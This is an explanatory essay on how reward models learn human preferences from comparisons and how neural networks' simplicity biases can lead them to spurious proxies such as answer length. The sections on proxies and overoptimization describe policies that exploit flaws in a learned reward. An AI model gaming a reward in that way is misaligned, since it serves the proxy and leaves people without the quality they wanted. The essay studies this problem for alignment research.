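# Simplicity bias in neural training and which human values reward models learn

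## Reward models and what it means to recover a human preference

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's response to a request. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which people look at two responses to the same request and say which is better. They use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers then use the scores to train a chatbot or to choose among several answers it has drafted. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

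Many scoring functions fit the same set of comparisons, and which one a network learns depends partly on how it is trained. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce its error, tends to find functions that are simple in one sense or another. This helps if the simplest function that fits is the one people had in mind. But the network may instead learn a rule like "longer answers are better" if that rule is simpler than the intended function and fits nearly as well.

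### Collecting the comparisons

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a large dataset made at the chip company NVIDIA, is an example of the work involved in collecting human preferences. The researchers took requests from logs of real chatbot conversations and generated two responses to each, using two different language models from a pool of 17. Three to five annotators independently rated each pair on a six-point scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or marked "neither response is valid", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and the dataset has 40,476 samples.

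The team cleaned the annotations before training the reward model. They dropped every sample that any annotator had marked invalid, kept the three annotations that agreed best for each remaining sample, and dropped the sample if those three were more than two points apart. They also excluded pairs whose average score was a tie from reward model training. The remaining labels agree very well with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though some of that agreement comes from the cleaning.

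Unfiltered judgments are less consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest in which ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better". If every choice has the same chance of matching the person's settled preference, 68% agreement between two sessions implies that this chance is about 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect model of each person's settled preferences would then match only about 80% of their labels on comparisons like these.

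### From comparisons to a score, and from a score to a policy

Developers usually start from a base model, a language model that has already learned from a great mass of text. They remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and add a linear layer that turns the model's hidden state (its internal vector for the request and response) into a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to request x. To connect scores with choices, they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

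P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a predicted preference of 50%. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training then adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the pair adds 0.13 to the total loss. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the pair adds 2.13, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When people split 70 to 30 over a pair, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 0.85. The size of the gap therefore reflects how contested a choice is, if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

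The next step is to train the policy, the model that produces responses. The usual objective is to maximize

average r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is the policy before this training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference because the reward model is accurate, if at all, on responses like those the annotators saw. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use the score. It leaves the policy unchanged, generates N answers from it, and gives the user the one with the highest score.

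Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form:

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the request, so subtracting the scores of two responses to the same request cancels it. The difference can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains the policy on the comparisons in one stage, using the policy's own log-probabilities as the reward. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this an implicit reward model, and they call a model that computes the score with an added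 linear layer an explicit one. Both kinds can share the same data, loss and base model.

Some tasks don't need a learned reward. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and developers now train directly on such checks. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that automatic checks capture a narrow notion of quality and provide little information about helpfulness, tone or safety, so learned rewards are still necessary for those qualities.

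### Intended preferences and proxies

People who collect comparisons want a reward model that ranks responses properly even in cases nobody labeled. The intended preference is the ranking people would want the model to follow, including in those cases, and to recover a preference is to learn that ranking. Annotators disagree, and Liu and colleagues treat it as an open choice whether to aim at the average preference, a subgroup's, or each person's own. The definitions below work for any of these targets once somebody has picked one.

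*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between core and spurious features of a response. The preference depends on core features, such as correctness. It does not depend on spurious features, but they predict the labels in training, and that correlation may disappear when the model is in use. Length and flattery are commonly suspected of being spurious. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more exactly, calling a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not vary with it when all the other features on the list are held fixed. This definition is relative to a particular distribution of requests and responses. Some answers are longer because they cover more, so length can carry real information in one dataset and none in another.

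A proxy is a learned reward that agrees with the intended preference on the training data and departs from it elsewhere. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a clear example in a small grid world where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. They trained a network on the true reward values, with no human noise, and its outputs matched them closely. They then tested it on hand-made scenes. When they deleted the goal block, the output was close to 1 when it should have been 0. When they included two goal blocks and placed the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 when it should have been 1. In effect, the network gave a high reward when no goal block was visible. During training, the block disappeared from view exactly when the agent covered it, so this rule gave the same rewards as the intended one. The two rules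 gave different rewards on the hand-made scenes because of distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

### Why comparisons leave the reward open

One kind of ambiguity in the reward is harmless. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on score differences, so adding the same arbitrary amount C(x) to the score of every response to request x does not change them. Rafailov and colleagues show that it does not change the best policy under the KL-penalized objective either.

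Reward functions that agree on the sampled pairs can rank other responses differently. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much various kinds of data, even in infinite amounts, determine about a reward in idealized problems with finitely many states. They note that if the states a system can reach in use are very different from those it could reach in training, the learned reward in the new states depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it choose one function over another when both fit the data. A preference for simple functions is one example. They add that ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same outcome. The grid world results support this, since policies trained on the faulty reward earned almost the same true return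 as policies trained on the correct one, even after Michaud and colleagues added a second goal block.

For language models, this freedom is large enough to measure. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were nearly equally accurate on held-out pairs. On a summarization task, they averaged 65.8% at the smallest model size, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten identically configured reward models and got widely varying scores for a single answer about who created Superman.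 That result is weaker evidence because some of the spread could be the harmless shift C(x), which can't affect the choice among 16 answers to one request.

In a made-up example, annotators label 100 training pairs, each with a correct answer and an incorrect one, and always choose the correct one. The correct answer is also the longer one in 90 of the pairs. The table compares two rules a reward model might learn from these pairs. The middle column shows the results with one label in five flipped at random, the noise rate implied by the retest above.

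| Rule | Pairs like the training data | Same pairs, one label in five flipped | Length unrelated to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the correct answer | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Prefer the longer answer | 90% | 74% | 50% |

On familiar data, the correctness rule is ten percentage points more accurate than the length rule with clean labels, but only six with noisy labels. All the evidence against the length rule comes from the ten pairs where the two rules disagree. Where length and correctness are unrelated, the length rule is right half the time. On the familiar data with clean labels, a model that scores every answer equally has a loss of 0.69 per pair. A model that uses only length can cut this by about half, to 0.33, by scoring the longer answer about 2.2 points higher.

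More data of the same kind would add pairs on which the rules disagree, but also nine times as many on which they agree. For a simplified class of policies, Moya and colleagues make the general point that reliance on a spurious feature arises from the training distribution, so more comparisons from that distribution do not remove it.

### Three tests of recovery

**The held-out test** measures whether the reward model agrees with people on new pairs from the same source as its training data. The usual measure is accuracy, which Razin and colleagues define as the share of pairs where the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Most published figures are held-out accuracies. In the example, "prefer longer" scores 90%, while accuracies around 70% are common on real data. A reward model can therefore pass the held-out test without having learned anything about correctness.

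**The broken-correlation test** uses pairs in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. In the example, the correct answer would be the longer one in only half the pairs, so the rule "prefer longer" would drop to 50% accuracy. Researchers also edit responses to get the same effect. Moya and colleagues change a response's spurious features while roughly preserving its core features, so a sound reward model should score the two versions about equally. Razin and colleagues paraphrase or translate the test responses, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. All these methods require somebody to think of the feature first, so a reward model found to ignore length may still rely on a feature nobody tested, such as confident wording.

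**The optimization test** checks whether the reward model still agrees with people on the outputs of a policy optimized against it. It doesn't require naming a feature in advance, because optimization favors whatever scores well. Liu and colleagues write the true value of a response as the learned reward plus an error term. In these terms, optimization will concentrate on responses where the learned reward is most inflated, including kinds of response that were rare or absent in the training data. Lamparth and colleagues accordingly separate the audit distribution, on which people evaluate a reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, on which its mistakes take effect.

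Human labels for this test are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty coefficient above). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

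More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's divergence. If data are the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases the gain by about 12%. However, both studies measure how well one network recovers another network's preferences, and the two networks may share blind spots that a person would not have.

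The optimization test checks how well the reward model ranks the policy's outputs, which is not quite the same as how good the policy turns out to be. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a reward model that ranks every response correctly can produce a worse policy than training with a less accurate one, although the perfectly accurate model is always the best choice for best-of-N. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. The quality of a policy is therefore only weak evidence of whether the reward model learned the intended preference.

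## What simple means for a neural network

Researchers use the word "simple" for at least four properties of a function: a short program can compute it, its output varies slowly as the input changes, changing one piece of the input rarely changes the output, and a network learns it early in training. These properties often occur together, but a function can have one without another. A short program can check whether a sum is right, yet changing one digit of a correct answer makes it wrong. "Prefer the correct sum" is therefore simple in program length but complex in its sensitivity to small changes. Whether a bias toward simple functions helps a reward model learn such a preference depends on which kind of simplicity the bias favors.

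### Short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on a fixed general-purpose computer. Switching programming languages changes K(f) by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, so researchers estimate it by listing the function's outputs in a fixed order and measuring how far a compression method such as Lempel–Ziv can shrink the list.

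Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used this estimate to study untrained networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function, so some functions may occupy far more of the weight space than others. The researchers tested this on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven bits allow 128 inputs and so 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38), nearly all of which the network can express. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

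If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, some appeared very often, and all the frequent ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The curve that fits the counts implies a probability of about 1 in 89 for the most common function and a range of 39 orders of magnitude overall, though ten billion samples can show only about the first ten of these directly. The pattern agrees with a general bound from information theory:

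P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, K̃(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. The bound limits the probability of complex functions but does not guarantee that every simple function is common.

An untrained network's bias toward simple functions appears to affect how well it works after training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by varying the strength of the bias. They used ten-layer networks on the same seven-bit problem, with a type of unit for which larger starting weights weaken the bias. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit 64 training labels perfectly, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance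 on the test inputs. On simple targets, networks with a strong bias did far better than chance and significantly better than networks with a weaker bias. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. The function that the strongly biased networks found most often was typically simpler than the target.

The bias has to be very strong to have this effect, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two trends cancel, and random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that training usually found one of them anyway.

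Mingard and colleagues describe training as the data ruling out functions and the bias ranking the ones that remain. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on 10% of inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. They multiplied these chances by the probabilities from untrained networks and could predict quite accurately how complex the trained networks' functions would be. The calculation assumes that some function can fit the labels exactly, but human comparisons contradict each other, so one counterexample doesn't rule out a wrong preference rule.

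Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, which allows for rules that fit the data imperfectly. The best rule minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. A complex rule is preferable when the dataset is large enough that its better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple spurious features to complex ones as the data grew, following the same path as an ideal compressor.

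In the earlier made-up example, "prefer the longer answer" matches 90% of clean labels and "prefer the correct answer" matches all of them. Under this account, recording the length rule's mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per pair. If the correctness rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 21,000 pairs. With one label in five flipped, the correctness rule saves only about 0.10 bits per pair, so it needs about 95,000 pairs. The figure of 10,000 bits is arbitrary, but this much label noise multiplies the data required by about 4.5 whatever figure is used.

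Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights toward zero during training, may also favor short descriptions. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that the smallest weight norm with which a network can compute f, in suitable units, approaches

K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. At this minimum, the norm roughly counts the nonzero weights. Each one carries information mainly through its position in the network, and recording the positions of N weights takes about N log₂ N bits. If the formula held exactly at finite sizes, a function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need about 50,000 nonzero weights.

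The theorem requires a network that applies the same layers repeatedly with a growing memory and stores its weights at a fixed precision. A reward model that computes its score in a single pass does not meet the first condition. The result also concerns only the smallest possible norm, which training may never reach. Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that common random distributions over weights do not reproduce the matching distribution over programs. So the theorem gives a reason why small weights and short programs might go together, but little evidence that they do in actual reward models.

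### Slow variation

Fourier analysis breaks a function of numerical inputs into waves of different frequencies. Low-frequency waves capture the broad trends and high-frequency waves the fine detail. Spectral bias is the tendency of a network to fit the low-frequency waves first. To state this exactly, write the error that remains after t training steps as a sum:

error(t) = α₁(t)φ₁ + α₂(t)φ₂ + …

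where the φᵢ are fixed patterns, such as sine waves, in order of rising frequency. In the definition that *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) uses, spectral bias means that αᵢ(t) shrinks faster for lower frequencies.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, and so on up to 50. The network fitted the lower frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest. Fitting the tall wave first would have removed far more of the error.

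Rahaman and colleagues give two related reasons why networks learn low frequencies first. Their networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, so they compute functions made of straight pieces. When such a function is broken down into waves, the strength of the waves falls off as a power of their frequency. Strong high-frequency waves require many pieces or steep slopes, and steep slopes require large weights. Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so the function can only become jagged gradually. The second reason is that a small change in the weights alters the low-frequency waves more than the high-frequency ones, so each training step corrects more of the low-frequency error.

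Cao, Fang and colleagues make this precise for very wide networks in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Nearby inputs affect each other strongly, so corrections to them add up when their errors have the same sign and largely cancel when the signs alternate. The kernel's eigenfunctions are error patterns that training shrinks independently, each at a rate roughly proportional to its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Cao and colleagues show that smoother patterns are easier to learn. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that, for one-dimensional inputs, learning a wave of frequency k takes time proportional to k², so a wave of frequency 50 would take about 100 times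 as long as one of frequency 5.

Rahaman and colleagues also trained a network on images of handwritten digits with artificial noise added to the labels. High-frequency noise did little harm to the network's best performance, because the network fitted the true labels before the noise. Low-frequency noise did more harm, because the network learned it along with the true labels. If preference training works similarly, random mistakes by annotators should do less harm than a consistent preference for, say, longer answers.

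### Low sensitivity

Sensitivity measures how much a function depends on each part of its input. For a function of several bits, the sensitivity at one input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all possible inputs. For text, researchers replace a token (a word or part of a word) instead of flipping a bit.

| Function of three bits | Output for 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | Average sensitivity | Inputs that no single flip affects |
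|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Parity (1 if the number of ones is odd) | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 |

The first-bit function has an average sensitivity of 1 because flipping the first bit always changes the output, and no other flip does. For majority, the inputs 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, since a single flip still leaves a two-to-one majority. Each of the other six inputs has sensitivity 2, since flipping either of the two matching bits changes the result. The average is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2) / 8 = 1.5. For parity, every flip changes the output of every input, so the average is 3, the highest possible value.

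Under this definition, "prefer the longer answer" usually has low sensitivity, because replacing one word in the longer answer leaves it longer. Correctness can be more sensitive, since it can depend on one digit or on the word "not".

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with LSTMs, an older design that processes a sequence one token at a time. With random weights drawn from a wide range, the transformers' sensitivity clustered near zero much more than the LSTMs' did. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

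They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, until the networks made no errors. The transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. This is good evidence that the learners themselves differ, because random labels contain no pattern that could favor a low-sensitivity function. In both kinds of network, sensitivity started low and rose during training. It also rose when the researchers trained networks to classify sentiment in two standard datasets of real text.

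Parity is hard for transformers to learn, although some settings of their weights can compute it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum, where a slight change in the weights ruins the fit. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Functions with no such inputs, including parity, take up zero volume in the weight space. A Boolean function chosen uniformly at random has only about a 63% chance of having even one such input, so the result can't be explained by how common these functions are among all Boolean functions.

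Kövér and colleagues also show that average sensitivity can be misleading. The first-bit function has an average sensitivity of 1 at any input length, while majority's grows with the square root of the length. Yet their theorem rules out the first-bit function, whose output always changes when the first bit flips. It does not rule out majority, because for exponentially many inputs no single flip changes the output. In their experiments, transformers learned both functions at moderate lengths. The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so the experiments are the better guide for sequences of ordinary length.

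### Simple statistics first

Networks also tend to learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image classifiers first use low-order statistics, such as the average value of each pixel and the covariances between pairs of pixels, and only later use patterns that involve more pixels at once. Refinetti and colleagues call this the distributional simplicity bias. It concerns which regularities in the data a network has picked up, whereas spectral bias concerns the shape of the function the network computes.

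Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by editing images of one class so that their averages and covariances matched those of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network classified more than 40% of the edited images as the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% by chance. This share later fell, often below chance, as the networks came to rely on higher-order patterns.

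For text, the corresponding low-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences. Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies are equivalent to the averages, covariances and higher moments of the tokens once each token is coded as a vector. They tested training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on artificial text that matched real text only in its token frequencies or in its frequencies of adjacent pairs. The models first did well on the single-token text, and soon after on the pair text. Their performance on both then got worse, before improving again as the larger models learned to pick up patterns from the text in front of them.

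In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) examined more complex interactions, such as the one in "not very good", where the meaning depends on all three words together. They trained a small transformer on a collection of Wikipedia articles and tested it on artificial copies of those articles, each of which preserved interactions only up to a certain number of tokens. For about the first 20 passes through the training data, the transformer did about equally well on all the copies. After about 60 passes, it stopped improving on copies that preserved only interactions among a few tokens, but it continued to improve on those that also preserved interactions among more tokens.

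In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that language models learn to represent syntax before semantics. They also argue that the field still lacks a theory of why training produces the behaviors it does.

A network that learns simple patterns first may still learn complex ones with enough data and training steps, so the order of learning is a better guide to the path of training than to its result. The order does affect the finished reward model if training stops early, or if the simple patterns predict the labels so well that little error is left to drive further learning.

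### Architecture or gradient descent?

Experiments on untrained networks show that some of the bias is present before gradient descent begins. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the output in three ways: the frequencies it contains, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compresses. Almost all the ReLU networks were simple by all three measures, at every depth and weight size they tried.

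However, not all neural networks have this bias. It disappears with some other types of unit when the weights are large. Two standard components of transformers strengthen it or make it more stable: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal values. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, has the opposite effect. Teney and colleagues built a network with no bias toward any frequency. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice, which suggests that gradient descent alone does not supply enough of a preference for simple functions.

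In one experiment, a search that used no gradients found networks that generalized as well, and as often, as those from gradient descent. The prediction by Mingard and colleagues provides similar evidence, since it uses probabilities from untrained networks to forecast what training will find.

The order in which a network learns depends on its architecture as well as on gradient descent. In the explanation of spectral bias by Cao and colleagues, gradient descent corrects different error patterns at different speeds, and the speeds come from a kernel that depends on the architecture. When Rahaman and colleagues made random changes to the weights of a trained network, the high-frequency waves deteriorated first. This suggests that these waves depend on precise combinations of weights and so take up little of the weight space. Functions that are slow to learn may therefore also be rare among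 random networks.

Training can also erase the effects of a network's starting point. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent on small batches of data and a low learning rate, every network fitted more than 99.5% of its training labels, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap. With Adam and similar optimizers, which adapt the size of each step and are common in language-model training, the gap was only about 4 percentage points. With a well-tuned standard training setup, the gap disappeared and accuracy was 94.2%.

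These results concern the scale of the starting weights. The bias that comes from ReLU units or layer normalization could persist, because those components remain in the network throughout training. A more basic difference is that reward models start from a pretrained language model, so the random weights in these experiments correspond to the start of pretraining. When training on human comparisons begins, the network already computes many complex functions of text, and preference training may only need to select among them.

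### Disagreements between the measures

In Teney and colleagues' experiments, the three measures of complexity gave similar results. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures on Boolean functions and found that they were correlated but captured different regularities. For particular functions, the measures can differ greatly. A very short program can compute the parity of a million bits, but parity has the highest possible sensitivity. A sine wave of frequency 50 takes only one more digit to write down than one of frequency 5, but a network takes much longer to learn it. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that the reverse is not always true.

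Simplicity can also depend on how the input represents the same information. Suppose a network receives three bits x₁, x₂ and x₃. Now recode them as

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, y₃ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. No information is lost, since the original bits can be worked out from the new ones. But the parity of the original bits is now just y₃, so its average sensitivity has fallen from 3 to 1. Meanwhile the original third bit has become y₂ ⊕ y₃, and its sensitivity has risen from 1 to 2. Kolmogorov complexity is much less affected by such changes, because a short program can convert between the two codes.

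Rahaman and colleagues found a related effect for spectral bias. When the data lie on a curved surface within a larger space, a more complicated surface can make high-frequency functions easier to learn, because a function that oscillates rapidly along a tightly folded path may vary slowly across the surrounding space.

Which features are simple for a reward model depends on how the layers of its pretrained language model recode the text. If the hidden state clearly encodes whether an answer is correct, a linear layer can extract that information, and correctness is a simple feature. If the hidden state encodes length clearly and correctness only faintly, length is simpler, even when the raw text is the same. A claim that a human value is "simple" or "complex" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the representation.

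### How much comes from the data

A bias toward simple functions helps only if the functions people want networks to learn are simple. Mingard and colleagues point out that a strongly biased learner does no better than an unbiased one on average across all possible target functions. Networks with this bias do well on images and text because both have a lot of structure.

It is difficult to tell a bias in the network from a regularity in its training data. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found spectral bias in modern image classifiers, but also found it sensitive to the low frequencies common in natural images. Belrose and colleagues found that simple statistics are enough to generate recognizable handwritten digits, so a network that relies on those statistics may just be using what the data contains. The experiments with random weights or random labels avoid this problem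 and still find a bias, but they don't show how much of the behavior of a network trained on real text comes from the bias and how much from the text.

The bias also suits some tasks better than others. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the main nonlinear functions inside small transformers with curves tuned to a particular task. The tuned transformers learned tasks such as adding numbers two to three times as fast as standard ones, but the improvements on ordinary language and computer code were small. They conclude that standard transformers suit natural language better than code and are poorly equipped to learn algorithms. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that the low-sensitivity bias can also make transformers fail outright when they learn from noisy inputs. Judging the style of an answer may therefore be easier for a reward model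 than checking its arithmetic, even if a short program could do the checking.

### What spectral bias can mean for text

Frequency describes how quickly an output changes as the input changes. This makes sense for sound or the brightness of a pixel, but it has no direct meaning for text, because sentences have no natural scale along which one gradually becomes another. So the results on sine waves do not define "low-frequency values" or imply that a reward model will learn them first.

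The language model's hidden state could serve as the numerical input. But an explicit reward model computes its score from the final hidden state with a linear layer, so the score cannot oscillate as that state moves along a straight line. All the complexity is in the earlier layers that turn text into the hidden state. Another option is to use the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel, which exist for text as well as for numbers and predict what a very wide network will learn quickly. But if "low frequency" just means "has a large eigenvalue", the claim that networks learn low-frequency rewards first is nearly circular, because eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues are by definition the ones the network learns faster.

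A third option is to count how many tokens interact. A term that depends on one token has degree 1, a term that depends on two tokens together has degree 2, and so on. Low degree then indicates simplicity, as low frequency does. Estimates in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) imply that terms of degree 15 or higher account for at most 2% of the total weight in the language models GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma on inputs of 256 tokens. In a separate test on three of the models, only about five to ten tokens in a sequence had a large influence on the output, and the first and last tokens had the most.

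This measures something like spectral simplicity in models of text, but it is limited evidence about rewards. None of the four models was a reward model. The estimates are also based on how a model responds to random noise in its numerical inputs, which does not correspond to realistic edits of a response. And they describe models after training, whereas spectral bias is a claim about the order in which a network learns.

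A narrower version of the idea would make sense for preferences. Length is a number, so researchers can plot a model's reward against response length at several points in training. Suppose annotators prefer longer answers up to 500 words and shorter ones after that. Spectral bias would suggest that the reward model first learns an upward or downward trend and only later the turning point at 500 words. The experiments with sine waves make this plausible, but only if the network represents length as something like a number on a scale.

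## How a preference for simplicity produces shortcuts

When a simple feature predicts the labels well, a network may learn to rely on that feature alone. The network then fails on data where the feature no longer goes with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) grouped many such failures under the name shortcut learning. Researchers already knew some of them as dataset bias, or as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious signals.

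### Shortcuts, overfitting and wrong labels

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape. It had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures favored shape over the other two rules, so the preference for position came from the network. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have learned the position rule.

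Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, because an overfitted rule already fails on new data from the same source. It also differs from learning from wrong labels. If annotators choose longer answers over better ones, a reward model that prefers length has learned their labels correctly, and a learner with no simplicity bias would learn the same preference.

| Problem | Training pairs | New pairs from the same source | Pairs where the correlation is broken |
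|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Right | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Shortcut | Right | Right | Often wrong |
| Consistently wrong labels | Matches the annotators | Matches the annotators | Matches the annotators, but not the intended preference |

Researchers can distinguish a shortcut from wrong labels by asking the original annotators to judge pairs in which the longer answer is worse. If the annotators choose the better answer and the reward model scores the longer one higher, the model has learned a shortcut.

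Geirhos and colleagues note that much larger datasets still contain shortcuts, because many of the correlations are natural. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass but then fail on a cow at the beach. One network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

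### Gradient starvation

The logistic loss used to train reward models helps explain why a network may stop learning after the easy feature. The correction from each pair is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives to the observed choice, so a pair changes the model very little once the model confidently predicts that choice.

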